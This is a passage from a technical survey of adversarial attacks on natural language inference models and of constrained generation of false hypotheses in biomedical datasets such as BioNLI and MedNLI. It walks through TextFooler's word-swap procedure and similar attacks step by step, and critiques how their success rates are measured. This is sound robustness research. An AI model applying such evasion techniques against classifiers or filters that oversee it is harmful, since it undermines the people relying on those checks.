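The transformation and the constraints together determine which edited versions of x the attack may use. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls this set the attack search space. A hypothesis with four content words and 50 possible replacements for each has 51⁴ versions, or about 6.8 million. A greedy search avoids trying them all by deciding on one word before moving to the next, which takes at most 200 trials in this example. A genetic algorithm is slower, and it keeps a pool of edited sentences and repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones.

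A program can check the goal by querying the model, but it cannot directly check that y is still the correct label for x′. The constraints substitute for that check. If they allow an edit that changes the correct label, the attack can record a correct answer as an error.

### TextFooler on one pair

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, became the standard attack for comparison. It needs no access to the model's weights, only its answers and its confidence in each label. One of the SNLI items they attacked has this premise and hypothesis:

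- Premise: A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball.
- Hypothesis: The child is at the beach.

Neutral is a sensible label, since people also take beach balls to swimming pools. TextFooler works through the hypothesis as follows. The confidence figures are invented for illustration.

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and queries the model. A word's importance is I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w), where F_y is the model's confidence in the correct label. If that confidence is 0.80 for the full hypothesis, 0.50 without "beach" and 0.70 without "child", the two words score 0.30 and 0.10. If a deletion makes the model switch to another label, the program adds that label's gain in confidence to the score. It then drops very common words such as "the".
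2. **Propose synonyms.** For "beach", it looks up as many as 50 of the nearest words in a table of word vectors, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The makers of this table adjusted the vectors to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. **Filter by part of speech.** "Beach" is a noun here, so only nouns remain.
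4. **Filter by sentence similarity.** The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector, compares the sentence before and after the swap. The program discards any candidate whose similarity falls below a threshold.
5. **Query the model with the remaining candidates.** If any of them changes the answer, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the word that lowers confidence in the correct label most, perhaps "shore" at 0.55, and returns to step 2 with the next word, "child".

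The attack ended with "The youngster is at the shore", which changed BERT's answer. It would have failed if it had run out of words to try before the answer changed.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test items from each dataset. BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI and from 85.1% to 9.6% on matched MNLI, though the attack changed fewer than a fifth of the words. When the program picked the words at random instead of using the ranking from step 1, accuracy on SNLI fell only to 59.2%.

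Step 4, the check on whole-sentence meaning, had little effect on NLI. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 4.0% to 3.6% and the average similarity between original and edited sentences from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues explain that the sentence encoder is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under about 20 tokens, and SNLI hypotheses average eight words.

### Replacement words from a language model

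A synonym table lists replacements without regard to context. TextFooler turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "show" and "testify" have similar meanings in some uses. Two attacks from 2020 instead take their replacements from BERT, which was originally trained largely to fill in blanked-out words from their context.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks an important word and takes BERT's 50 most likely replacements, or inserts a mask beside the word for BERT to fill. The results are more fluent, but a replacement can read fluently and still change the meaning. In "the food was good", for example, BERT may well replace "good" with "bad". The attack relies on a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 to reject such words.

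In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) leave the word being replaced visible while BERT predicts alternatives, which keeps the predictions closer to its meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT still does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so they remove antonyms with a dictionary, but they describe this step only for sentiment tasks. Antonyms are at least as much of a problem in NLI, where Glockner and colleagues used them to make contradictions. If an antonym changes the correct label to "contradiction", a target model that gives that answer would be counted as fooled.

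The table compares the two attacks on BERT's hypotheses, using figures from Li and colleagues.

| | SNLI: accuracy after attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per item | MNLI matched: accuracy after attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 78 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.4 | 12.4 | 16 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 19 |

BERT-Attack changes about one word per SNLI hypothesis. Attacks on the premise lowered accuracy less than attacks on the hypothesis. BERT's accuracy on SNLI after premise attacks was 16.1% with BERT-Attack and 20.8% with TextFooler.

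### Generating a new hypothesis

*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) uses a two-stage method to generate whole hypotheses instead of swapping words. The researchers wanted to find errors that could plausibly occur in use, unlike errors on sentences such as "One man testify the ransom money".

One attack finds the words that most influence the target model's answer. It has two versions. One uses LIME, which hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the target's output. The other uses integrated gradients, which requires access to the target's weights. Both keep the 20% of tokens with the most influence.

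In the second stage, the researchers train a small GPT-2 model to write text from a list of influential words and a label, using items that the target classifier got right. To generate an attack, they give the model the influential words from an item with a different label, such as entailment for words from a contradiction. The model can omit these words, which constrained decoding would prevent. For a premise about Kobo Town, a band from Toronto, it generated "Kobo Town is based in Canada". The premise entails this hypothesis, but the classifier got it wrong.

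Gabriel and colleagues started from items in ANLI, a set that people wrote to make earlier models fail, and attacked a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned on MNLI. They also tested the items on a BERT model that they had not used in the search. This model was trained on a related task that pairs questions with sentences. HotFlip, one of the comparison methods, uses gradients to choose word swaps.

| Method | Judged natural (%) | Success against DeBERTa (%) | Success against BERT (%) |
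|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 57 | 57 | 46 |
| HotFlip | 64 | 33 | 38 |
| NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 73 | 31 | 43 |
| NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 89 | 27 | 42 |

DeBERTa made fewer errors on the more natural items, but on BERT the differences between the four methods were small enough to be due to chance, with 150 items per method. Making an attack's items sound natural therefore seems to reduce its effect most on the model it targets. Fine-tuning a model on 150 of these items did not noticeably change its score on the hard part of SNLI.

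A small generator often writes items that don't match the requested label, so Gabriel and colleagues had three workers label each item after it was generated. TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack skip this step and keep the original example's label.

### Whether the label survives the edit

Jin and colleagues found a case where replacing a word with a similar one changes the correct label. "A kid is running" follows from a premise about a kid in a red hat who is running. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl", the hypothesis becomes neutral, since the kid could be a boy. A film review would keep its sentiment after the same swap, but in NLI a slightly more specific word is often enough to change the label. High similarity between the old and new hypotheses is therefore weak evidence that they relate to the premise in the same way.

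Two people also labeled a shuffled mix of original SNLI items and edited versions produced by attacking 100 sentences. The original and edited versions received the same label in 85% of cases. This suggests that most edits preserve the label, especially since part of the remaining 15% is probably ordinary disagreement between annotators, which is common in SNLI.

Later checks were less favourable. Morris and colleagues suspected that people call two sentences similar whenever they differ by only a few words, so they asked people directly whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Both averages are below 4, the score for "agree". One edit had changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. Readers could also tell altered sentences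 from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those ratings cover film and business reviews, not NLI, and other evidence also comes from related tasks. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people asked to spot duplicate questions were only 71.5% accurate on pairs edited by TextFooler, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer". On three sentiment datasets, annotators identified the original sentiment in 84–85% of BAE's word-replacement items and 79–83% of TextFooler's, compared with 90–96% of unedited ones.

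Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds until people agreed that its edits preserved meaning. The new version requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and runs a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT is the share of correctly answered items that it can edit so that BERT gets them wrong. This rate fell from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI. The word threshold caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate on SNLI was 69.8%.

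They conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion is less certain for NLI, because they chose the thresholds from ratings of edited reviews and nobody rated the NLI edits. Strict thresholds can also reject good edits, and an attack with almost no edits left to try will fail against even a fragile model.

The experiment by Morris and colleagues shows that an attack's success rate depends as much on its constraints as on the model. Jin and colleagues had reported success rates of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack against an older SNLI model, but TextFooler's advantage came from its looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods on film reviews under the same constraints, the genetic one did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1%, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

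### What AdvGLUE discarded

In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues built a fixed benchmark, AdvGLUE, from the output of many attacks on five language tasks, including NLI. For MNLI, they attacked a sample of development items using three models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas) and filtered the results in two stages.

The automatic stage kept only items that all three models got wrong. It also removed word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words and kept the sentence-level edits closest to the original. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining item. An item stayed in the test set if at least four of them chose its original label.

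| Attack on MNLI | Success rate before filtering (%) | Success rate after filtering (%) | Share of successful items discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 61.5 | 1.6 | 97.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 65.0 | 2.6 | 96.1 |
| TextBugger, mainly typing errors | 69.4 | 8.9 | 87.1 |
| Average of eight attacks | 65.5 | 3.8 | 93.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of items were discarded because they changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but people never saw most of the discarded items. The automatic stage removed around 60–80% of the candidates, many because they did not cause errors in all three models, which is unrelated to whether the label is right. Of the items that reached the crowd workers, roughly 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed with each other, and another 20–30% because they agreed on a different label. The workers therefore rejected about half to two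 thirds of the items they read, which is well below 90% but still far too many to use raw attack output as a test set.

Typing errors fared best, probably because a reader can work out the intended word from a misspelling but cannot tell that "girl" replaced "kid". After filtering, the workers' agreement on MNLI items, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.33 to 0.67, which is comparable to other NLI datasets.

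### A stricter success rate

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that published success rates are exaggerated, and propose a new formula. The usual rate takes all the items that a model originally got right and counts the share for which an edit produces a different answer from the original label. In the new version, an edited item x′ counts as a success only if it meets three conditions:

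1. The model's answer to x′ differs from the original label.
2. The original label is still correct for x′.
3. A detector, trained to spot altered text, classifies x′ as real.

One study ran five attacks on 19 models fine-tuned on MNLI. In a sample of 100 items, GPT-4 judged whether each label was still correct after the edit. The study also used a detector to reject edited items, a BERT model trained on ordinary items and TextFooler's edits of them. Because a detector that rejected everything would make every attack fail, the study also reported how often it rejected unedited items, which was 6.6% on MNLI.

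TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% under the usual formula to 6%. Even the smallest drop on MNLI, for the character-editing attack DeepWordBug, was 51.5 points.

These figures combine two problems, edits that change the correct label and edits that a detector catches. By GPT-4's judgement, about 40% of the labels changed under three of the attacks, more under BAE and fewer under DeepWordBug. If 40% of TextFooler's edits changed the label, at least 55 points of its 94.9% would still be real errors, so the detector must account for much of the fall to 6%. The detector was trained on TextFooler's output, so that attack is especially easy for it to catch. Counting detection makes sense for protecting a deployed system but not for a test set, where a model's wrong answer to a correctly labelled item is an error whether or not a detector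 would have flagged the item.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, when used as a judge, is also wrong 10–20% of the time. One of them checked 100 MNLI items each from TextFooler and DeepWordBug by hand, and found 35% of TextFooler's items incomprehensible or too unclear to label, against 17% of DeepWordBug's. On news articles, where the task is only to name the topic, TextFooler's share was 12%. This small check by a single reader is some of the most direct evidence that word swaps are poorly suited to NLI.

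### Large language models

In the same hand check, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 80.0% of the TextFooler items that the reader could label and 84.3% of the DeepWordBug ones. It scored 85.6% on ordinary MNLI items in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so the edits seem to have lowered its accuracy only a little. But the attacks had searched for errors in other models, and the comparison excluded the unclear items.

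By the usual measure, greater size did not protect the models that Gupta and colleagues attacked directly, as the 94.9% for GPT-2 XL illustrates. Their largest targets had about 13 billion parameters, and all were fine-tuned on the task. They did not attack proprietary models or models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest prompted models of 2026. TextFooler needs the model's confidence in each label to rank words, so it must be modified to attack a service that returns only text.

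### Comparing models on attacked items

An automated attack edits the test sentences separately for each model, which makes scores hard to compare across models. TextFooler reduced accuracy on SNLI to 3.5% for InferSent, 5.1% for ESIM and 4.0% for BERT. These scores are also too close to zero to be of much use in judging which model is more robust.

Giving all three models the same items also biases the comparison if the items were selected using one model's errors. Jin and colleagues collected the SNLI edits that one model had misclassified and tried them on the other two. The zeros in the table are each model's accuracy on the edits chosen because it had misclassified them.

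| Items that defeated | InferSent's accuracy (%) | ESIM's accuracy (%) | BERT's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0 | 62.7 | 67.7 |
| ESIM | 49.4 | 0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 58.2 | 54.6 | 0 |

Each model scores lower than the other two on the items made against it. The choice of target also affects how the other two compare. InferSent does better than ESIM on items made against BERT, although ESIM is more accurate on ordinary SNLI.

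AdvGLUE reduces this dependence by requiring every item found by search to cause errors in three models, but those models come from only two families. The large BERT that Wang and colleagues tested scored 28.7% on the matched MNLI items, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is unsurprising, because the filter removed every searched item that a similar BERT got right. But ELECTRA, which was not used in the search, scored only 14.6%, so the bias is not simply against the models that were used. The benchmark's MNLI score also mixes different kinds of test. Of its 1,864 test items, 773 were not produced by searching for a model's errors. They come from the stress tests, from ANLI or from adding distracting text such as random web links.

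## Biomedical hypotheses generated under entity and relation constraints

Most readers can see that "girl" no longer matches "kid" in an attacked SNLI item, but few could spot a similar mismatch in a sentence about protein signalling. Paying experts to write thousands of items would be slow and expensive. In *BioNLI*, Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022) instead used programs to build a dataset of the same name. For each item, a model must decide whether the experiments described in a research abstract support a statement about how one protein or chemical affects another.

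True statements of this kind are easy to find because scientists often end an abstract with one. False ones rarely appear in papers, so Bastan and colleagues created them in nine ways, seven using simple rules and two using a text generator. All nine use lexico-semantic constraints, which are rules about which words, entities or relations a sentence must or must not contain, chosen so that its label is known. Unlike TextFooler, whose edits must keep an item's label, BioNLI needs edits that change it, so an item is mislabeled whenever the altered statement is still true.

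### From an abstract to a true hypothesis

The true hypotheses come from a procedure that Bastan, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *SuMe*, had developed for summarising papers on PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. It has three steps:

1. Keep abstracts that end with a sentence containing a phrase such as "we conclude that". That sentence becomes the hypothesis, and the sentences before it become the premise.
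2. Run REACH, a program that extracts relations between molecules, to find a pair in which one (the regulator) activates or inhibits the other (the regulated entity). Put tags around both names to mark their roles.
3. Keep the conclusion if a classifier predicts that it explains how or why the relation holds. The classifier learned from 886 sentences that graduate students in biomedicine had rated.

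BioNLI has 13,489 true hypotheses. Its premises run from 3 to 15 sentences, compared with a single caption in SNLI.

Nobody checked these pairs for BioNLI itself, but five experts had read 125 of the SuMe examples. They found the entities and their relation correct in 90% of them, and judged that 15% of the conclusions required background knowledge missing from the abstract. BioNLI labels all such conclusions as entailed. Whether that is right depends on how much background knowledge the task allows, and a model that relies only on the abstract could be marked wrong for rejecting them.

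One of the paper's examples is an abstract reporting that abscisic acid (ABA), a plant hormone, raised the pH inside barley cells from 7.11 to 7.30 within 45 minutes, before the gene RAB-16 became active. Preventing the rise strongly reduced the gene's activity, but raising the pH artificially did not switch the gene on. The scientists therefore conclude that the pH increase is essential for activating the gene but not sufficient.

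The tags in this example mark pH as the regulator and ABA as the regulated entity, but the experiment showed the hormone ABA changing the pH. This reversal is presumably one of the extraction errors that the SuMe experts found in about a tenth of cases, and it affects one of the false hypotheses below.

### Seven rules for making a conclusion false

The table shows how each rule changes the phrase "ABA-induced pH increase" or the words near it. Square brackets stand for the tags where they matter, and the paper's abbreviations follow the rule names. Bastan and colleagues give no ABA version for two of the rules.

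| Rule | What the program does | Result for the ABA conclusion | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap (SEN) | Exchanges the two names but leaves the tags in place | [regulated] pH-induced [regulator] ABA increase | 2,000 |
| Position swap (SEP) | Exchanges the two names together with their tags | [regulator] pH-induced [regulated] ABA increase | 2,000 |
| Inside entity (SRE) | Replaces one name with another of the same type from the premise | – | 15 |
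| Outside entity (SREO) | Replaces one name with another of the same type that is not in the premise | integrin-induced pH increase | 1,524 |
| Verb negation (VNeg) | Reverses the polarity of a randomly chosen verb | the increase "is not correlated with" the gene's activity | 810 |
| Number swap (SN) | Replaces a number with a different one from the premise | – | 314 |
| Opposite term (LPR) | Replaces a word such as "inhibition" or "increase" with its antonym | ABA-induced pH decrease | 340 |

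The name and position swaps work on every conclusion, but the number swap needs a number in both the conclusion and the premise. For the training data, Bastan and colleagues made at most one false version of each conclusion. For the development and test data, they made as many as the rules allowed, so 4,000 of the 7,126 false test hypotheses are name or position swaps. The test set also has 2,000 true hypotheses.

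BioNLI has only two labels, so a false hypothesis may contradict the premise or merely lack support. The "pH decrease" version contradicts the measurements, while the integrin version lacks support because the abstract never discusses integrin.

None of the rules guarantees a false statement. For example, if an abstract showed that two proteins activate each other, swapping their names would turn one true statement into another. Bastan and colleagues did not have anyone check the rule-generated items.

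### NeuroLogic decoding

Rules leave most of the original sentence intact, so a model might detect the edit without understanding the biology. To get completely new sentences, Bastan and colleagues used NeuroLogic decoding, an algorithm designed to make a language model include some phrases and avoid others (Lu, West and colleagues, *NeuroLogic Decoding*, 2020).

A language model generates one token at a time, and a decoding algorithm selects which continuations to keep. Ordinary beam search keeps the k most probable partial sentences at each step. NeuroLogic decoding also tracks the constraints on each partial sentence.

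Let D(a, y) be true if phrase a occurs in sentence y. A required phrase is then D(a, y), and a forbidden phrase is ¬D(a, y). The algorithm combines these conditions into clauses joined by "and", and the conditions within a clause are joined by "or". A recipe generator might have this formula:

(beef ∨ steak) ∧ garlic ∧ ¬beans

The output has to mention beef or steak, mention garlic, and leave out beans. Among possible sentences y for an input x, the algorithm looks for the one that maximises

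P(y | x) − λ′ × (number of clauses that y fails),

where P is the language model's probability and λ′ is a large penalty. There are far too many sentences to check them all, so it uses a modified beam search.

At any point, each clause is in one of four states. The garlic clause starts as open and becomes satisfied for good once "garlic" appears. The beans clause starts as satisfied for now and fails for good if "beans" appears. A clause that mixes required and forbidden phrases can also go from satisfied for now back to open. The algorithm uses these states to choose which partial sentences to keep:

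1. **Extend.** Add every token in the vocabulary to each of the k partial sentences.
2. **Prune.** Discard any candidate with a clause that has failed for good. Then discard those that are not among the most probable candidates, or not among those that satisfy the most clauses.
3. **Group.** Put candidates together if they have satisfied the same clauses for good. Without this step, the beam could fill up with sentences that all meet the easiest constraint first and then have trouble with the rest.
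4. **Select.** Rank the candidates within each group by P + λ × m, where P is now the probability of the latest token and m is the largest completed fraction of any required phrase still missing. If "apple tree" is required, "The boy climbs an apple" has m = 1/2. Take the best candidate from each group in turn until there are k again.

At the end, the algorithm picks the best-scoring sentence from those that satisfy the most clauses. It makes about as many calls to the language model as ordinary beam search, however many constraints there are. An earlier method, constrained beam search, makes 2^C times as many calls for C constraints, or 1,024 times as many for ten.

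Lu and colleagues tested the algorithm on CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence containing a given set of everyday words. With T5-large, the share of required words in the output rose from 89.7% to 98.5%. The algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee that the output meets the constraints, and a program that depends on them still has to check it.

### Two ways of generating false conclusions

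For both neural methods, Bastan and colleagues used a T5-large model fine-tuned on SuMe to generate the relation and conclusion from the evidence. They split the data into five parts and generated conclusions for each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model had been trained on the real conclusions for the part it was given.

**Free generation (GEN)** uses the model's mistakes, which are common. When experts read 100 outputs from the best SuMe generator, they found that the evidence supported only 53. To select the mistakes automatically, Bastan and colleagues kept an output only if it named both entities, gave the wrong type of relation (such as activation instead of inhibition) and scored below 0.45 on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to the real conclusion. Only 216 outputs in the whole dataset passed.

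**Constrained generation (GEN-ND)** adds NeuroLogic decoding, with one of three types of constraint:

- **Swapped roles.** Require both names, each with the other's tag. If the original has [regulator] A and [regulated] B, the new sentence must contain [regulator] B and [regulated] A.
- **Inside entity.** Require one of the original entities and a randomly chosen entity from the premise in place of the other. Keep the sentence only if it meets both requirements and its similarity to the original is below 0.9.
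- **Forbidden roles.** Forbid the two original names with their original tags.

Together they produced 790 items. In one successful example, according to the premise, changing the proton gradient across a yeast cell's membrane had no detectable effect on the transport of uracil, one of the building blocks of RNA. The real conclusion is that this gradient probably does not drive uracil out of the cell. The generated conclusion is that a proton gradient and ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, help uracil leave. It is fluent and on topic, and a reader can reject it only by finding the relevant result in the abstract.

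The method can fail, as in the ABA example, where BioNLI labels a true hypothesis as not entailed. The generated hypothesis states that the ABA-induced increase in pH precedes the expression of RAB-16, and the abstract contains nearly the same sentence. The hypothesis also correctly tags ABA as the regulator and pH as the regulated entity. The swapped-roles constraint would produce exactly these tags, because the original tags were wrong and the constraint reverses them.

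This item is a mistake that the constraints cannot detect, because they only control which names appear and with which tags. The forbidden-roles constraint is especially weak here because a sentence can easily avoid two tagged phrases and still be true.

### Scores with and without the premise

Bastan and colleagues fine-tuned PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT, two encoders pre-trained on biomedical papers. They trained each one twice, once on full items and once on the hypotheses alone, as a baseline. The table gives recall, the percentage of false hypotheses that the model rejected.

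| False hypotheses | Test items | PubMedBERT, hypothesis only | PubMedBERT, with premise | BioLinkBERT, hypothesis only | BioLinkBERT, with premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 2,000 | 90 | 96 | 91 | 97 |
| Position swap | 2,000 | 92 | 97 | 93 | 98 |
| Outside entity | 1,524 | 69 | 98 | 64 | 99 |
| Verb negation | 810 | 81 | 91 | 82 | 86 |
| Opposite term | 340 | 56 | 56 | 48 | 59 |
| Number swap | 314 | 64 | 82 | 54 | 81 |
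| Constrained generation | 102 | 47 | 60 | 53 | 56 |
| Free generation | 21 | 33 | 57 | 33 | 57 |
| Inside entity | 15 | 33 | 50 | 33 | 50 |

A model that rejected everything would get 100% in every row, so these figures mean little without the rate at which the model rejects true hypotheses. The paper doesn't give that rate, but it gives an F1 score for true hypotheses, which combines the share that the model accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. BioLinkBERT's F1 was 77% with the premise and 68% without. If these scores cover the whole test set, BioLinkBERT rejected about 22% of true hypotheses with the premise and 12% without it.

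BioLinkBERT rejected over 90% of the name and position swaps without seeing any evidence, but only about 12% of the true conclusions. Bastan and colleagues attribute this to the tags, because the entity tagged as the regulator tends to be the subject of a normal conclusion and the regulated entity the object, so a model can recognise a swap from tags in the wrong places.

This explains the position swaps, but not the name swaps, which leave the tags where they were. The models must be using another clue to detect those. In the ABA conclusion, pH is followed by "(i)", for "intracellular", and the swap produces the meaningless "ABA(i)". A model trained on biomedical papers may also have learned which of two molecules usually regulates the other. Retraining the hypothesis-only models without tags would show how much the tags matter, but the paper reports no such experiment.

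Both models identified over 80% of the verb-negation items from the hypothesis alone, probably because "not" is a clue, as "nobody" is in SNLI. In the ABA example, negating the verb also produces an odd sentence in which the pH increase is not correlated with the gene's activity "and even precedes" it.

The premise helped most with outside entities, raising BioLinkBERT's recall from 64% to 99%. But a model can solve these items by checking whether both names occur in the abstract, even if it can't identify how they relate. The number swaps are better evidence of comprehension because the false number also comes from the abstract. On those items, the premise raised BioLinkBERT's recall from 54% to 81%.

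### How hard the hardest categories are

Bastan and colleagues report an overall score in the mid 70s and conclude that the task is far from solved. They give both models 76% on all false hypotheses with the premise, which matches a plain average of the nine recalls. The 15 inside-entity items therefore count as much as the 2,000 name swaps. If every item counts equally, BioLinkBERT rejected about 93% of false hypotheses with the premise and 80% without it. That average is also flawed, because more than half of the items are swaps that the models could catch without the premise.

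BioLinkBERT rejected 56% of the constrained generations but only about 22% of the true conclusions, so it could tell them apart to some extent. The paper describes performance on the generated items as barely better than chance because the models rejected only slightly more than half of them, but a model that guessed at random would reject true and false hypotheses equally often. It is unclear how much of BioLinkBERT's ability to distinguish them came from reading the evidence, since its recall without the premise was already 53%.

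The hardest categories are also the smallest, so their scores are imprecise. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for BioLinkBERT with the premise.

| False hypotheses | Test items | Recall (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite term | 340 | 59 | 54–64 |
| Constrained generation | 102 | 56 | 46–65 |
| Free generation | 21 | 57 | 37–76 |
| Inside entity | 15 | 50 | 27–73 |

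The inside-entity score of 50% also cannot come from 15 items, because 7 correct answers give 47% and 8 give 53%.

When given the premise, PubMedBERT scored four points higher than BioLinkBERT on hypotheses generated under constraints, a difference of about four items. The data can't show which model is better on these items, or whether constrained hypotheses are harder than freely generated ones.

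The best evidence of a real weakness comes from the opposite-term rule, which only replaces words with antonyms. It has 340 test items, and PubMedBERT's recall was 56% both with and without the premise. The models were evidently poor at checking whether an abstract reported an increase or a decrease, which matters a great deal in biology. Some items may be mislabelled, but a large share would have to be to explain recall this low.

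Categories that were rare in the test data were also rare in the training data, so Bastan and colleagues also trained the models on a smaller, more balanced set. BioLinkBERT's recall on constrained generation then rose from 56% to 68%, but its F1 on true hypotheses fell from 77% to 69%, which implies that it rejected about 31% of them instead of 22%. Most of the apparent gain could therefore come from rejecting more hypotheses in general, although recall on opposite terms fell from 59% to 49%.

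### What the experts checked

Experts agreed that 22 of 25 freely generated hypotheses and 21 of 25 constrained ones did not follow from the abstract. Together, these results give the paper's figure of 86% correct negatives. With only 50 items, the 95% interval is about 74% to 93%. For the constrained hypotheses alone, it is 65% to 94%.

The check covered only the two neural methods, which supply 123 of the 7,126 false test hypotheses. The paper's introduction and conclusion refer to a sample of "these negative examples", which could suggest that the check covered all nine methods. The main text says two graduate students did the checking, but the limitations section says one expert did.

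If 16% of constrained generations are actually entailed, a perfect reader would reject only 84% of them. BioLinkBERT rejects only 56%, so wrong labels probably don't explain the whole gap. But they make the category look harder than it is, because some correct answers are counted as errors, as in the ABA example.

Bastan and colleagues also examined 50 items that BioLinkBERT got wrong. In 26% of them, two entities had similar or overlapping names. Another 20% depended on a detail of phrasing, such as a hyphen that reverses which entity acts on which, and 18% involved an abstract that described two related experiments. These are plausible difficulties for a reader of scientific text, and identifying them is more useful for diagnosis than the overall score.

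### Consistency across versions of one conclusion

BioNLI has several false versions of each conclusion in its development and test sets, so it can also be used to test whether a model gets every item in a related group right. This is stricter than average accuracy, because a model that accepts both "ABA increases pH" and "ABA decreases pH" gets half of that pair right without identifying which one the evidence supports. Benchmarks based on clinical trials also measure consistency.

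Bastan and colleagues report that, on the development set, the models did not get every item right in any group, where a group is a true conclusion and all its false versions. The models got at least 70% of the items right in only 30% of groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the models lack robust reasoning.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the scores by category. If BioLinkBERT did about as well on the development set as on the test set, it would have made about 800 errors on false hypotheses and 660 on true ones. Even if each error fell in a different group, fewer than 1,500 of the 3,000 groups would contain one, so at least half should be completely right. Bastan and colleagues used the development set to choose the best version of each model, so performance there is unlikely to have been much worse than on the test set. Either the consistency figures contain an error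 or they measure something the paper doesn't explain. They are weak evidence of inconsistency until someone repeats the calculation.

### Large language models on BioNLI

The two encoders date from the early 2020s. Researchers have since included BioNLI in broader medical benchmarks for large language models. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it as one of six datasets to test 56 models in 12 languages. Before translating the source datasets, they removed incomplete, irrelevant or disorganised entries, but they do not mention removing entries with wrong labels.

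In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models or model settings on 150 BioNLI items, with no examples in the prompt. Some of the English results are below, next to the same models' scores on 75 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA.

| Model | BioNLI (%) | MedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.3 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.0 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3 | 76.0 |
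| o4-mini | 74.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 92.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.7 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.3 |

With 150 items, each BioNLI score near 78% has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the order of the top six models means little. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored about as well on BioNLI as Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, but more than 20 points lower on MedQA.

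These models may differ less in the skill that BioNLI tests. Wrong or debatable labels could also be lowering the better models' scores, because a model that correctly accepts a generated statement is marked wrong if BioNLI labels that statement as false. Reading the items that all the strong models got "wrong" would help to decide between these explanations.

The sample item in *HealMed* has no role tags, which were one clue available to the 2022 encoders. Removing the tags also makes each name swap a duplicate of the matching position swap, because the two edits differ only in their tags. A version of BioNLI without tags therefore needs only one item from each pair.

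Chen and colleagues also renamed the labels to "entailment" and "contradiction". In their sample item, the premise describes a study of whether the drug sucralfate prevents ulcers in rats, and the hypothesis credits a different drug, tubastatin A. The listed answer is "contradiction", but a study of one drug does not contradict a claim about another. A model has to choose that label because "neutral" isn't an option.

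These scores are not comparable with those of the fine-tuned encoders, which were trained on thousands of BioNLI items and could learn patterns introduced by the programs that generated them. The overall scores also combine true conclusions with all types of false ones, so they don't show whether newer models still fail to distinguish an increase from a decrease.

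## Edited and templated statements about clinical trials

Having doctors write hypotheses should avoid the extraction errors that mislabelled some BioNLI items, but it does not prevent artefacts. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, built MedNLI by the same method as SNLI, with sentences from patients' clinical notes as premises and doctors in place of crowd workers. They ran the hypothesis-only classifier that Gururangan and colleagues had used. Its F1 was 61.9% on MedNLI, between its scores on SNLI and MNLI.

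Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, identified the writing habits that produced artifacts in MedNLI. Entailed hypotheses tend to replace a specific term in the note with a generic one, or to add a word about probability, duration or the patient's response. Neutral hypotheses mention conditions or behaviours that often accompany or cause the patient's illness. Contradictions deny the premise outright or describe the patient as healthy. For an invented note about a man with pneumonia, a doctor might write that he has an infection (entailed), that he smokes (neutral) and that his lungs are clear (contradiction).

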